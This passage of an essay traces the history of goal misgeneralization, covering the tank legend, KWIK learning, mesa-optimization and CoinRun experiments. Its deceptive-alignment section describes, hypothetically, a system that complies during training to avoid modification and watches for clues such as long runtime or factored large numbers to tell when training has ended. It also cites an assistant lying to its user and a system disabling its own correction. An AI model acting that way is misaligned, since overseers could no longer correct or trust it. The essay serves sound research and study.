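*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many variants of the tank story, which disagree about the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how someone developed the film. Stories that vary this much are often untrue, and the essay concludes that the incident probably never happened. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He told Yudkowsky in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had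 confirmed this.

A real project in the 1960s worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. One of its researchers, Laveen Kanal, recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, adds that even the earliest sources call the story a legend or possibly apocryphal, and that nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to say what happened.

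"Parable" was therefore the right word, and the argument doesn't depend on the story being true. Shah and colleagues cite a real classifier of skin lesions that was more likely to label an image malignant if it had a ruler in it. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that sorted types of bugs on microscope slides remarkably accurately. His team had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was telling the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

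The Dreyfus article also points out, though later retellings omit this, that one need not describe the network as having failed to generalize. One could instead say that it had "all along been acting on a different definition" of the category. This observation, about a network that probably never existed, came thirty years before *Goal Misgeneralization* and is close to the distinction between losing a capability and keeping it for the wrong purpose.

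### One problem under two names

Taylor and colleagues write that Amodei and colleagues discuss "a very similar problem" under the name robustness to distributional change. They say that their framing differs only slightly and that "the underlying technical challenge is the same." So by the end of 2016, people working on inductive ambiguity identification regarded two of the three proposed ancestors of goal misgeneralization as a single problem.

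That makes distributional shift and inductive ambiguity less like competing explanations of where goal misgeneralization came from. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) remark in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, slides for a talk that August, that research agendas often contain similar problems framed differently.

The difference they name concerns scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues list as a separate problem. It is the problem of training a system when people can evaluate only a small part of what it does. MIRI's version of the ambiguity problem partly overlaps with it, because it includes recognizing when the training data are insufficient to specify the correct reward function.

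This matters more to the origin of goal misgeneralization than the word "slightly" suggests. When a system's data don't settle which reward is correct, the uncertainty is about what the system should be trying to do, not about a fact such as what someone said to a speech recognizer in a noisy room. CoinRun involves this uncertainty about goals. Like Amodei and colleagues, MIRI's researchers don't fully separate a mistaken belief from a wrong goal, but their version of the problem explicitly includes goals.

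### How a learner can know what it knows

Taylor and colleagues reviewed several methods that might detect ambiguity. Ordinary neural networks are notoriously overconfident. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time, which is not good enough where a single error could be very costly. KWIK learning, short for "Knows What It Knows," promised more. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, had defined it as a kind of game:

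1. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, H, and an error tolerance, ε. One hypothesis in H is true, but the learner doesn't know which.
2. An input arrives. It can be anything, including an input that an opponent picked to cause trouble.
3. The learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥, which means "I don't know."
4. An answer must be within ε of the truth. One worse answer and the learner fails the whole run.
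5. After a ⊥, the learner sees the correct answer, or a noisy observation of it, and can use this to rule out hypotheses.

A learner could avoid being wrong by always outputting ⊥, so the definition also limits how often it may do so. The learner may fail a run, but only with probability below some small δ.

When H is finite and the observations contain no noise, there is a simple way to play. The learner keeps every hypothesis that its observations haven't contradicted. If they all give the same answer to a new input, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs ⊥ and sees the correct answer, which must contradict at least one of them. Each ⊥ therefore removes at least one hypothesis, and when only one is left there is nothing to disagree about, so

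$$\text{number of } \bot\text{s} \le |H| - 1.$$

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there without a certain peacemaker, and the owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With ten patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorized what happened with each group of patrons might have to say it for all 1,024 possible groups.

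Refusing to guess can make learning much slower. Suppose the rule is that certain switches out of n must all be on. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes before it has learned which ones. A KWIK learner may need to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which for 40 switches is about a million.

Li and colleagues motivate the framework with an example about an agent rather than a classifier. The agent has to find the cheapest path through a network of links. Each link has three features, each 0 or 1, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, which the agent doesn't know. It tries the shortest path and observes that a [1, 1, 1] link costs 3 and a [1, 0, 0] link costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit these observations, but they imply that the path it took costs 13 and the other two cost 14. An agent that settled on those weights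 would take the same path forever, even though one of the others really costs 12.

A KWIK learner doesn't settle on any weights yet. It has never seen a [0, 1, 1] link, but it can subtract one observation from the other to conclude that the link's cost is 3 − 1 = 2. No combination of its observations gives the cost of a [0, 0, 1] link. It therefore tries the path that contains such links, finds that their cost is 0, and so identifies the lowest-cost route.

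The [0, 1, 1] link shows that an unfamiliar case need not be ambiguous. A system that asked about every new kind of link would ask about this one, even though it could work out the answer itself. The two 2016 problems therefore don't have quite the same "underlying technical challenge", because a distributional shift can give a learner new inputs whose correct answers its data already determine.

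### The coin, with and without the right hypothesis

We can apply KWIK learning to CoinRun by having each hypothesis predict the reward for an attempt from how the attempt ended. The "coin" hypothesis predicts 10 if the agent touched the coin and 0 otherwise. The "right end" hypothesis predicts 10 if the agent reached the right-hand end and 0 otherwise. We set the error tolerance at 1.

In training, the two hypotheses always agree, because an agent that reaches the coin has also reached the right-hand end, and one that dies on the way has reached neither. Even after 100,000 levels, the learner can't rule out either hypothesis.

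Now the coin moves to the middle of the level, and the agent runs past it to the end. "Coin" predicts 0 and "right end" predicts 10, so the learner outputs ⊥. A person tells it that the correct reward is 0, which rules out "right end." With two hypotheses, the limit is 2 − 1 = 1 question, so the learner will never need to ask another. The learner only judges outcomes, so something else would still have to play the game and act on its judgments.

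The result depends on "coin" being in the set. Suppose the set instead contains "right end" and "tall wall," which predicts a reward for reaching the wall that stands at the end of every training level. When the agent runs past the coin to the end, both hypotheses predict 10, so the learner wrongly answers 10 without asking anyone.

Asking can even make things worse. Suppose the learner first sees a level with the tall wall in the middle, where the agent reaches the wall but neither the coin nor the right-hand end. The two hypotheses disagree, so the learner asks, and a person truthfully answers 0. This rules out "tall wall" and leaves only "right end," so the learner will never ask again.

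In general, the learner can discover that the true hypothesis is missing if its observations rule out every hypothesis it has, but that can't happen here once training is over. The learner sees a correct answer only after its hypotheses disagree, and since the only possible rewards are 0 and 10, at least one hypothesis must have predicted that answer and is not ruled out.

Taylor and colleagues recognized that assuming the set of hypotheses contains the true one, called realizability, is a serious weakness. They also noted that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. A variant that tolerates some violations of realizability may need exponentially many labels, even if every hypothesis is a weighted sum.

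MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a written version of the 2016 talk, describes an attempt to weaken the assumption. The learner has a prior Q, which gives each possible rule f a probability before any data arrive. Q may be wrong, but it must contain a "grain of truth" about the unknown correct prior P:

$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}\,P(f) \quad \text{for every } f.$$

If k is 10, the learner must give at least 2% probability to a rule whose true prior probability is 20%. Early results suggested that a learner could do well under this assumption in some settings. But the learner still has to give "coin" some probability. Designers who think of listing "coin" and "right end" separately could also move the coin in training, so a method that needs the list in advance helps least with the ambiguities nobody has thought of.

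### Booking a flight

An example in the appendix of *Goal Misgeneralization* is closer to MIRI's problem than the game-playing agents are. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features, which are the cost, the number of stops and whether the trip includes a night flight. It searches for weights that predict Alice's choices, then books the flight that scores highest.

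Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3]. She dislikes expense, night flights more, and stops most of all. The assistant happens to find [1, −5, 2], which treats expense and night flights as attractive. The first six rows of the table show the two choices in the training data. The last two rows show an added test with two non-stop flights.

| Choice | Cost | Stops | Night flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
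|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second, Alice's pick | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| Test | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| Test | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Alice's weights and the learned weights both give her pick the highest score in both training choices. In the test, her weights score the cheap daytime flight highest, while the learned weights score the expensive night flight highest. In Shah and colleagues' test case, the assistant likewise books the worst flight available.

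Alice picked the only non-stop flight both times, so her choices say little about anything except stops. This is visible in the algebra. The requirement that her picks score highest gives four inequalities, which reduce to three:

$$w_{\text{stops}} \le 3w_{\text{cost}}, \qquad w_{\text{stops}} \le w_{\text{night}} - w_{\text{cost}}, \qquad w_{\text{stops}} \le w_{\text{night}} + w_{\text{cost}}.$$

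A strong enough dislike of stops satisfies all three, whether the other two weights are positive or negative. An assistant that kept both sets of weights would find that they give different results on the test and could ask Alice. Her answer would rule out [1, −5, 2], but many other sets of weights would remain possible.

This example supports the strongest argument for descent from MIRI's problem, which is that goal misgeneralization results from an unnoticed inductive ambiguity. The data fit several goals, training settles on one, and nothing draws attention to the others. The general model in *Goal Misgeneralization* has the same structure. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings of a system's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Shah and colleagues call the feedback in such cases "underspecified" rather than incorrect.

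One of their suggested remedies is also nearly the same as the one MIRI wanted. They propose representing all the functions that behave well in training and deferring to humans where those functions disagree, and they cite a later version of the KWIK paper. They warn that requiring unanimity may be too cautious.

Taylor and colleagues at MIRI came close to describing goal misgeneralization itself. They write that it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a system has learned what people really want, rather than "a superficially similar set of goals" that differs in cases nobody has discovered yet. They add that ambiguity identification can help. The passage introduces another of their eight problems, how to get a system to imitate humans reliably, and they don't treat this worry as a separate problem. But it shows that they had this kind of failure in mind in 2016, which is harder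 to show for Amodei and colleagues.

### Where the match breaks down

Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of building a detector, whereas goal misgeneralization is a failure, so strictly speaking neither can be a special case of the other. A defender can reply that MIRI wanted the detector because of the failure, which seems enough to preserve the resemblance. Soares first describes a system that learns a simple wrong rule from correct labels and acts on it by building animatronics, and only then proposes that systems should ask about ambiguities.

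Still, starting from the detector leads to different research. The KWIK method for finite sets treats all surviving hypotheses alike, however complicated they are. The researchers who demonstrated goal misgeneralization wanted to know which goal a system would learn, and that depends on its inductive biases. One remedy Shah and colleagues suggest is to understand these biases well enough to change them, which wouldn't require the system to notice ambiguity.

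Another objection is that MIRI's problem concerns classifiers and systems that learn values from labeled examples, not policies trained on a correct reward. This has some force against the 2015 text. Soares mentions training by reward in a footnote but sets it aside, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could take control of its reward channel. His concern was a system that pursues reward too strongly, whereas the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, its only source of reward.

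The objection is much weaker against the later texts. Taylor and colleagues name reinforcement learning as one way for a system to learn what people want, and they illustrate KWIK learning with hypotheses about whether "the user cares about brightness." The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* covers any kind of learning. Shah and colleagues even suggest that the skin-lesion classifier can be seen as having the wrong goal of detecting rulers. By that standard, the classifier in the tank parable has a wrong goal too.

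The demonstrations pose a harder problem because their training data are not always ambiguous. In the gridworld with monsters, the agent earned rewards for apples and never for shields, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, the training data contained the information needed to tell the intended goal from the wrong one. A KWIK learner would have dropped the hypothesis that shields earn rewards as soon as the agent picked one up and got nothing. The agent learned to overvalue shields anyway, because collecting them worked well while monsters were around.

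The data did not leave this case undetermined in MIRI's sense, because the agent's own experience already showed what earned a reward, so it had no need to ask a person. This holds even though a defender could count a hypothesis as plausible if it does nearly as well as the best one, in which case "always prefer shields" would survive training.

A system can also pursue the wrong goal after someone has resolved the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule Alice's meetings with friends, which were always in restaurants. During the pandemic, she tells it to set up a video call. The assistant understands what she wants, but it lies to her about vaccines to persuade her to meet at a restaurant instead. Asking questions helps only if the system then pursues the goal that the answers specify.

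Soares had considered a similar case, in which a system that rates animatronics highly might predict that further training data would lower that rating, and remove the mechanism that lets it learn from the data. He treats this under corrigibility, the problem of building systems that accept correction, rather than under ambiguity identification. By 2015, then, MIRI had considered much of what people now worry about in goal misgeneralization, but had divided it between separate problems.

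Shah and colleagues do not claim that goal misgeneralization descends from MIRI's problem. Their discussion of related work covers mesa-optimization, specification gaming and robustness, but not inductive ambiguity. The MIRI texts were published too early to mention a link. The case for descent therefore rests on the resemblance between the problems and a shared interest in KWIK learning. That shared interest is weak evidence of contact, because Li and colleagues presented KWIK at a major machine learning conference in 2008, and anyone looking for a learner that can output "I don't know" could have found it there without reading MIRI's work.

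## The case for descent from mesa-optimization

Goal misgeneralization is linked to MIRI's problem mostly by resemblance, but its link to mesa-optimization is documented. Within months of the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimization, its lead author was publicly discussing how to demonstrate the failure it described. Rohin Shah, later a joint first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, was one of the people who replied. The case is weakest on the ideas themselves, because mesa-optimization is a claim about what happens inside a trained model, while the demonstrations of goal misgeneralization showed only what trained models did.

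### A search that produces a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the cap's designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure and can't be inferred from good results alone.

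Training searches the possible settings of a network for ones that score well on whatever the designers measure. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The network that training finds might also run a search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the best. It would then be a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion for choosing would be its mesa-objective. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta", since the extra optimization happens one level below the base optimizer instead of one level above.

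Nobody writes the mesa-objective. If the mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy for its own objective, then

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's settings and π for a policy. Training, on the left, selects the settings whose policy does best on the base objective. The network, on the right, selects the policy that best serves its mesa-objective. Training scores only the policy, so it can't distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior on the training data.

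This creates two alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective capture what the designers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. In CoinRun the reward was correct, so the designers had solved the outer problem.

Training need not produce a mesa-optimizer at all. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but the best programs for Go search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favor search, and they offer a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest evenly among the situations. Each situation then gets

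$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x², an arbitrary choice. With only one kind of situation, the best x is half a bit, so nearly all the optimization comes directly from training. With ten kinds, the best x is 5 bits. With twenty, it is 10 bits, and building the searcher uses the whole training budget. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

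### Evolution and "optimization daemons"

Hubinger and colleagues' main illustration is the mismatch between what evolution selects for and what people want. Plants pass on their genes through fixed responses, while humans also make plans, mostly for goals other than spreading their genes. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers with a different objective. They don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

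The worry is older than Hubinger and colleagues' paper. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of it back to at least 2016, when Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons" on Arbital and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote about the universal prior, an idealized method of prediction. Researchers posed the other two problems, distributional shift and inductive ambiguity, that same year. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the system sound too much like a person.

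Langosco and colleagues also use the evolution analogy, but this is weak evidence of descent from mesa-optimization. They found the same analogy in a 2010 paper on reinforcement learning by Satinder Singh and three co-authors, who made the point without using the idea of mesa-optimizers.

The explanation that goes with the analogy is a closer match. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading genes. To know not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need that calculation. Proxies save a mesa-optimizer computation in the same way, so training may favor them. This fits Langosco and colleagues' expectation that agents favor simple, dense proxies.

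### Red doors and yellow gems

A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across different situations. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not across the situations it might meet later. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a pseudo-aligned system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not," which could serve as a definition of goal misgeneralization.

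*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of an agent trained in mazes, where it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same rewards. The agent then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It might reliably go to the blue door, which would be robust alignment, or reliably go to the red objects, which would be pseudo-alignment. A footnote adds that it might also fail to generalize at all.

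Langosco and colleagues' maze with the yellow line has almost the same design.

| | Red-door maze | Yellow-line maze |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Thought experiment | Experiment |
| Target in training | Red door | Yellow diagonal line |
| Same kind of object, new color | Blue door | Red diagonal line |
| Same color, new kind of object | Red object that isn't a door | Yellow gem |
| Result | None | Agent chose the gem 89% of the time |

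If the two mazes are the same test, the agent followed the color, as Hubinger and colleagues feared. But they had specified that the reward was for doors of any color, so their maze had a right answer, which the yellow-line maze lacked.

The red-door example also doesn't need a mesa-optimizer. An agent with a fixed rule such as "steer toward red" would reach the red objects just as reliably. The paper defines "pseudo-aligned" to apply only to mesa-optimizers, so the term could not describe that agent. The example therefore describes a wider failure than the one the paper defines, and the later demonstrations fit this wider failure.

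Another example from the 2019 account fits MIRI's problem poorly. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Training can't distinguish them by their behavior, even though the ten-second delay before the reward shows that it comes from the lamp. The gridworld with monsters has the same structure, with shields in place of the button. On this point, the 2019 account matches the later experiments better than either of the 2016 problems does.

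Hubinger and colleagues also use the example of a cleaning robot to distinguish two ways a proxy can work in training. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy happens to achieve the base objective. A robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor leaves the floor clean, until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. In instrumental alignment, the system pursues the base objective as a means to its own objective. A robot whose objective is a full vacuum cleaner cleans the floor to collect the dust, but if it discovers the soil in a potted plant, it will vacuum that instead.

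Hubinger later predicted that researchers would see the side-effect type first, since the other type requires more planning. The game-playing demonstrations match this prediction. Agents that went right reached the coin as a side effect, and agents that collected keys opened chests as a side effect. Langosco and colleagues call the keys an "instrumental goal". This is confusing because, in the 2019 terminology, an agent that pursues keys and opens chests along the way is side-effect aligned.

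### How the search dropped out

In August 2019 Vladimir Mikulik published *2-D Robustness*, a short note on an idea that he and three of his co-authors had developed while working on the paper. Since a mesa-optimizer can either lose its competence or competently pursue the wrong objective, Mikulik proposed measuring robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. More robustness is then not always better, since one might prefer a totally confused system to one that competently pursues the wrong objective. He admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either axis.

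Mikulik calls mesa-optimization "a kind of robustness problem." *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is more precise, classing inner alignment as a robustness problem but not the appearance of an unwanted mesa-optimizer. It still treats pseudo-alignment as a failure under distributional shift, and it adds the distinction that Amodei and colleagues had left out. Langosco and colleagues write that Mikulik and the 2019 paper were perhaps the first to distinguish the two failures explicitly. Mikulik compares them to what Christiano had called benign and malign failures.

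The next step was to look for the second kind of failure in a real system. Hubinger published a list of possible projects, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which includes searching for proxies that a model pursues competently in new situations. He thought researchers might need to build an optimization step into the network to make this work.

In September 2019 Hubinger developed one project in detail. An agent would train on small mazes where a green arrow marks the exit, then enter a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. If it went to the arrow instead of the exit, that would show that its capabilities had generalized but its objective had not. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger with the idea for their cheese maze, though they reversed the roles, making the object the intended goal and the place the proxy.

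Hubinger worried about demonstrating something trivial. If the intended reward is identical to another throughout training, nobody should be surprised when the agent follows the other one. This objection applies to CoinRun, and less to keys-and-chests, where keys and rewards were only loosely connected. He also thought the agent had to be running an internal search, because otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize.

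Shah, who had drawn up a similar proposal, disagreed with this last requirement. He replied that a network could learn rules of thumb that didn't look like search and still worked well in new situations, and that one could infer its objective from its behavior. He guessed that if only the arrow moved, the agent would probably either do what was intended or fail in the way Hubinger wanted. If the maze also grew, he expected the agent to simply break.

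In December 2019 Matthew Barnett, who had suggested the keys-and-chests game, argued that the definition of a mesa-optimizer was too narrow. A small network could play his game with a simple rule, such as following the wall until a key comes into view and then heading for it. The network would behave like a key-maximizer without searching through options. Barnett thought that even humans, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, don't meet the definition, because people seldom compare many options against an explicit objective. He preferred the term "malign generalization", which applies regardless of how the system works inside.

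One reply to Barnett compared three prisoners. The first thinks only of escape, the second never plans one, and the third lives like the second but spends an hour a day planning his escape. A psychologist would group the third with the second, but a prison architect would group him with the first. Similarly, a system that searches only some of the time might be as dangerous as one that always searches, so Barnett's point about humans matters less than it seems. But this shows only that occasional search is enough to make a system dangerous, while Barnett claimed that search isn't necessary.

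One of the 2019 paper's authors largely conceded that point. He said the claim he cared about was that a system's goals can differ from its reward, and he regretted that the term "mesa-optimizer" tied this claim to a theory of search. Shah strongly agreed with Barnett, though he noted that Barnett had written the post right after the two of them talked. So by the end of 2019, Shah, who would co-lead the DeepMind study, already held the view that the study's definition later expressed.

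Hubinger adopted separate names in November 2020, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. He assessed a system by its behavioral objective, roughly the goal that a perfect observer would infer from what it does. The system has objective robustness if pursuing that goal perfectly would not lead to bad results by the standard of the base objective. It has capability robustness if it pursues that goal well even in new situations. Inner alignment now applied only to mesa-optimizers and became one way of achieving objective robustness. A system that isn't a mesa-optimizer can have objective robustness without inner alignment.

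Shah also had reservations about this. In a comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he wrote that he expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model size, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021) kept Hubinger's term when they announced the CoinRun and maze results in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is Jack Koch's username). They posted it under the tag "Inner Alignment", and the researcher Neel Nanda commented that he would be excited to see more empirical work around inner alignment. The results were therefore part of the discussion around the 2019 account from the start.

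### Was the CoinRun agent searching for anything?

The main objection to descent from mesa-optimization is that nobody showed that any of these agents contained a search process. Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization."

Their agents' networks had no memory and saw one frame of the game at a time, so any search would have had to fit into a single pass through the network before each move. Such a search is possible, but Hubinger and colleagues thought memory would make search more likely. They also expected most networks of their time to learn finely tuned rules of thumb, because developers used much more computing power to train a network than to run it. So by the standards of the 2019 theory, the CoinRun agent is probably not a mesa-optimizer.

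Langosco and colleagues did examine one internal part of the agent, the critic. During training, the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and another part, the actor, chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In levels where the agent could pass through the wall, it did so every time it got there (n = 114). If the actor had been trying to reach the situations that the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall. This counts against the critic's estimates, the most obvious candidate for an internal objective, though the actor could still have been searching for something else.

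Of the examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the hypothetical flight-booking assistant is closest to the 2019 account, because it chooses flights by an explicit, learned score. But its designers wrote the step that compares the flights, and training supplied only the weights. A full mesa-optimizer would also have learned to search.

A defender of descent can reply that nobody could have run the experiment this objection asks for. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately left out concrete examples. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because researchers could see little of what happens inside networks and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. Anyone who didn't want to wait for evidence had to study behavior.

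Besides the mesa-objective, the 2019 paper defines the behavioral objective, a term that Hubinger used again in 2020 and that Langosco and colleagues use for the goal an agent appears to pursue. In the 2019 account, a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective causes a gap between the base objective and the behavioral objective. Goal misgeneralization is the second gap, whatever its cause, so the experimenters kept the behavior the 2019 paper described but not its explanation.

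This reply is persuasive, but it relies on a general category that is slightly older than the account of mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues took the idea of the second gap from a 2018 paper by Leike and others, who called it the "reward-result gap." The 2019 paper added a possible cause and the contrast with incompetence.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes a middle position, explaining goal misgeneralization in terms of internally represented goals. These include learned models of reward, but also less explicit representations that play a similar role in systems that don't plan with a model of the world. On this view, a wrong goal is something inside the network, so behavior alone can't show whether a network has a wrong goal, but the network doesn't have to perform search to have one.

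### Which problem contains the other

Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization "a type of goal misgeneralization" in which the model searches for ways to achieve an explicitly represented objective. But Langosco and colleagues call mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization "two distinct behaviors", either of which can occur without the other.

| | Keeps the intended goal in new situations | Competently pursues another goal |
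|---|---|---|
| Model searches internally | Robustly aligned mesa-optimizer | Misaligned mesa-optimizer, and also goal misgeneralization |
| Model doesn't search internally | Ordinary successful generalization | Goal misgeneralization without mesa-optimization |

The table supports Langosco and colleagues on the literal question, since a robustly aligned mesa-optimizer hasn't misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues presumably meant misaligned mesa-optimizers, and reading them that way removes most of the disagreement. Langosco and colleagues also note that a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power in the situations it trained on, whereas their definition of goal misgeneralization requires a new situation.

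If Shah and colleagues are right, mesa-optimization is a special case of goal misgeneralization, so goal misgeneralization can't be a kind of mesa-optimization, as descent would suggest. The idea could still have grown out of mesa-optimization historically, because people often reach a general idea by dropping an assumption from a narrower one. Shah and colleagues describe their definition this way, saying it doesn't need the "structural assumptions" that Hubinger and colleagues made. Shah and Barnett were already dropping those assumptions in the arguments of 2019.

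If goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization are distinct, as Langosco and colleagues hold, neither is a special case of the other, and the only possible link of descent between them is historical. The 2019 account of mesa-optimization would then have given researchers a reason to look for goal misgeneralization and some ideas about where to look, but it would not have defined the failure they found.

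Langosco and colleagues say in a footnote that misaligned mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization may be equivalent if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. They chose a different term to stress the connection with generalization to new situations and to avoid relying on a notion of optimization. The possible equivalence looks like the best support for descent, but it requires widening the 2019 definition, much as Barnett wanted, because the 2019 paper explicitly uses "mesa-optimization" to mean search.

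Usage still varies. Shah and colleagues treat "inner misalignment" as another name for goal misgeneralization, although in the 2019 paper inner alignment concerns only mesa-optimizers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization, which it describes as a separate route to a harmful goal and one that "may conceal itself by design."

### Deceptive alignment

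Concealment is the part of the 2019 account that the experiments didn't touch. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer that knows what its training rewards and behaves accordingly, but only to keep training from changing its objective. They call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

1. The system's objective must extend beyond the next change that training makes to its settings.
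2. The system must be able to model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
3. It must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, because training will stop or because it can do something to stop it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the system's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The system makes five attempts, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training corrects it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A system that understood the setup would therefore do what the base objective requires until training ended.

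The agents of 2021 and 2022 showed no deceptive alignment. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin openly, and nothing suggests that it represented itself as being in training. The partner-following agent ignored its penalties, whereas a deceptive system would pay close attention to them. Shah and colleagues discuss a deceptive system only as a hypothetical. Deceptive alignment is also a form of instrumental alignment, since the system pursues the base objective as a means to its own objective. The game-playing agents showed side-effect alignment instead.

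Distributional shift would also play a different part. Moving the coin only exposed the CoinRun agent's goal, whereas a deceptive system would look for such changes as evidence that training had ended. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might notice that it had been running for longer than usual, or that it had come across the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factored during training. Removing every such clue seems infeasible to them, and they see the underlying problem as the wrong objective that training gave the system, rather than the shift.

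Whether deceptive alignment counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the same dispute about search. In 2020 Hubinger classified it as a failure of inner alignment if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise as a failure of objective robustness. Either way, it would be much harder to find with the kind of test that exposed the CoinRun agent, because a deceptive agent that believed it was still in training would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it.

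## The case that it was a new problem, matched to older ones afterwards

Distributional shift, inductive ambiguity and mesa-optimization each resemble goal misgeneralization closely enough to look like its origin. It may have several origins, or people may be able to find a resemblance in almost any older problem once they know the new one. The last of the four answers is that the second explanation is right, and that researchers first established goal misgeneralization as a problem in 2021 and 2022 and matched it to older ones later.

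### What the two teams said was new

Langosco and colleagues make the case most directly, writing that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work" and claiming the first empirical demonstrations of it. They also call it a natural category because, like adversarial attacks, in which someone alters inputs to fool a network, it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. The best support for this is the point in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better predictions can reduce incompetence while making a wrong goal more harmful.

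The word "academic" limits the claim. Langosco and colleagues credit earlier non-academic discussions and the 2019 texts. Neither team claims that the idea had no predecessors, which would be the strongest version of this answer. The defensible version is that an informal worry became a research problem once someone had defined the failure and produced it.

Shah and colleagues claim a different kind of novelty in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They say they are the first to apply the idea to a shift that an agent causes itself, as the tree-chopping agent did, and to a language model that learns from a few worked examples. Their definition doesn't require reinforcement learning or an internal search, so it can group systems as different as a gridworld woodcutter and a model that asks "What's 6?" by what went wrong. On DeepMind's website, they contrasted goal misgeneralization with specification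 gaming, introducing it as a "more subtle mechanism" by which a system can come to pursue undesired goals.

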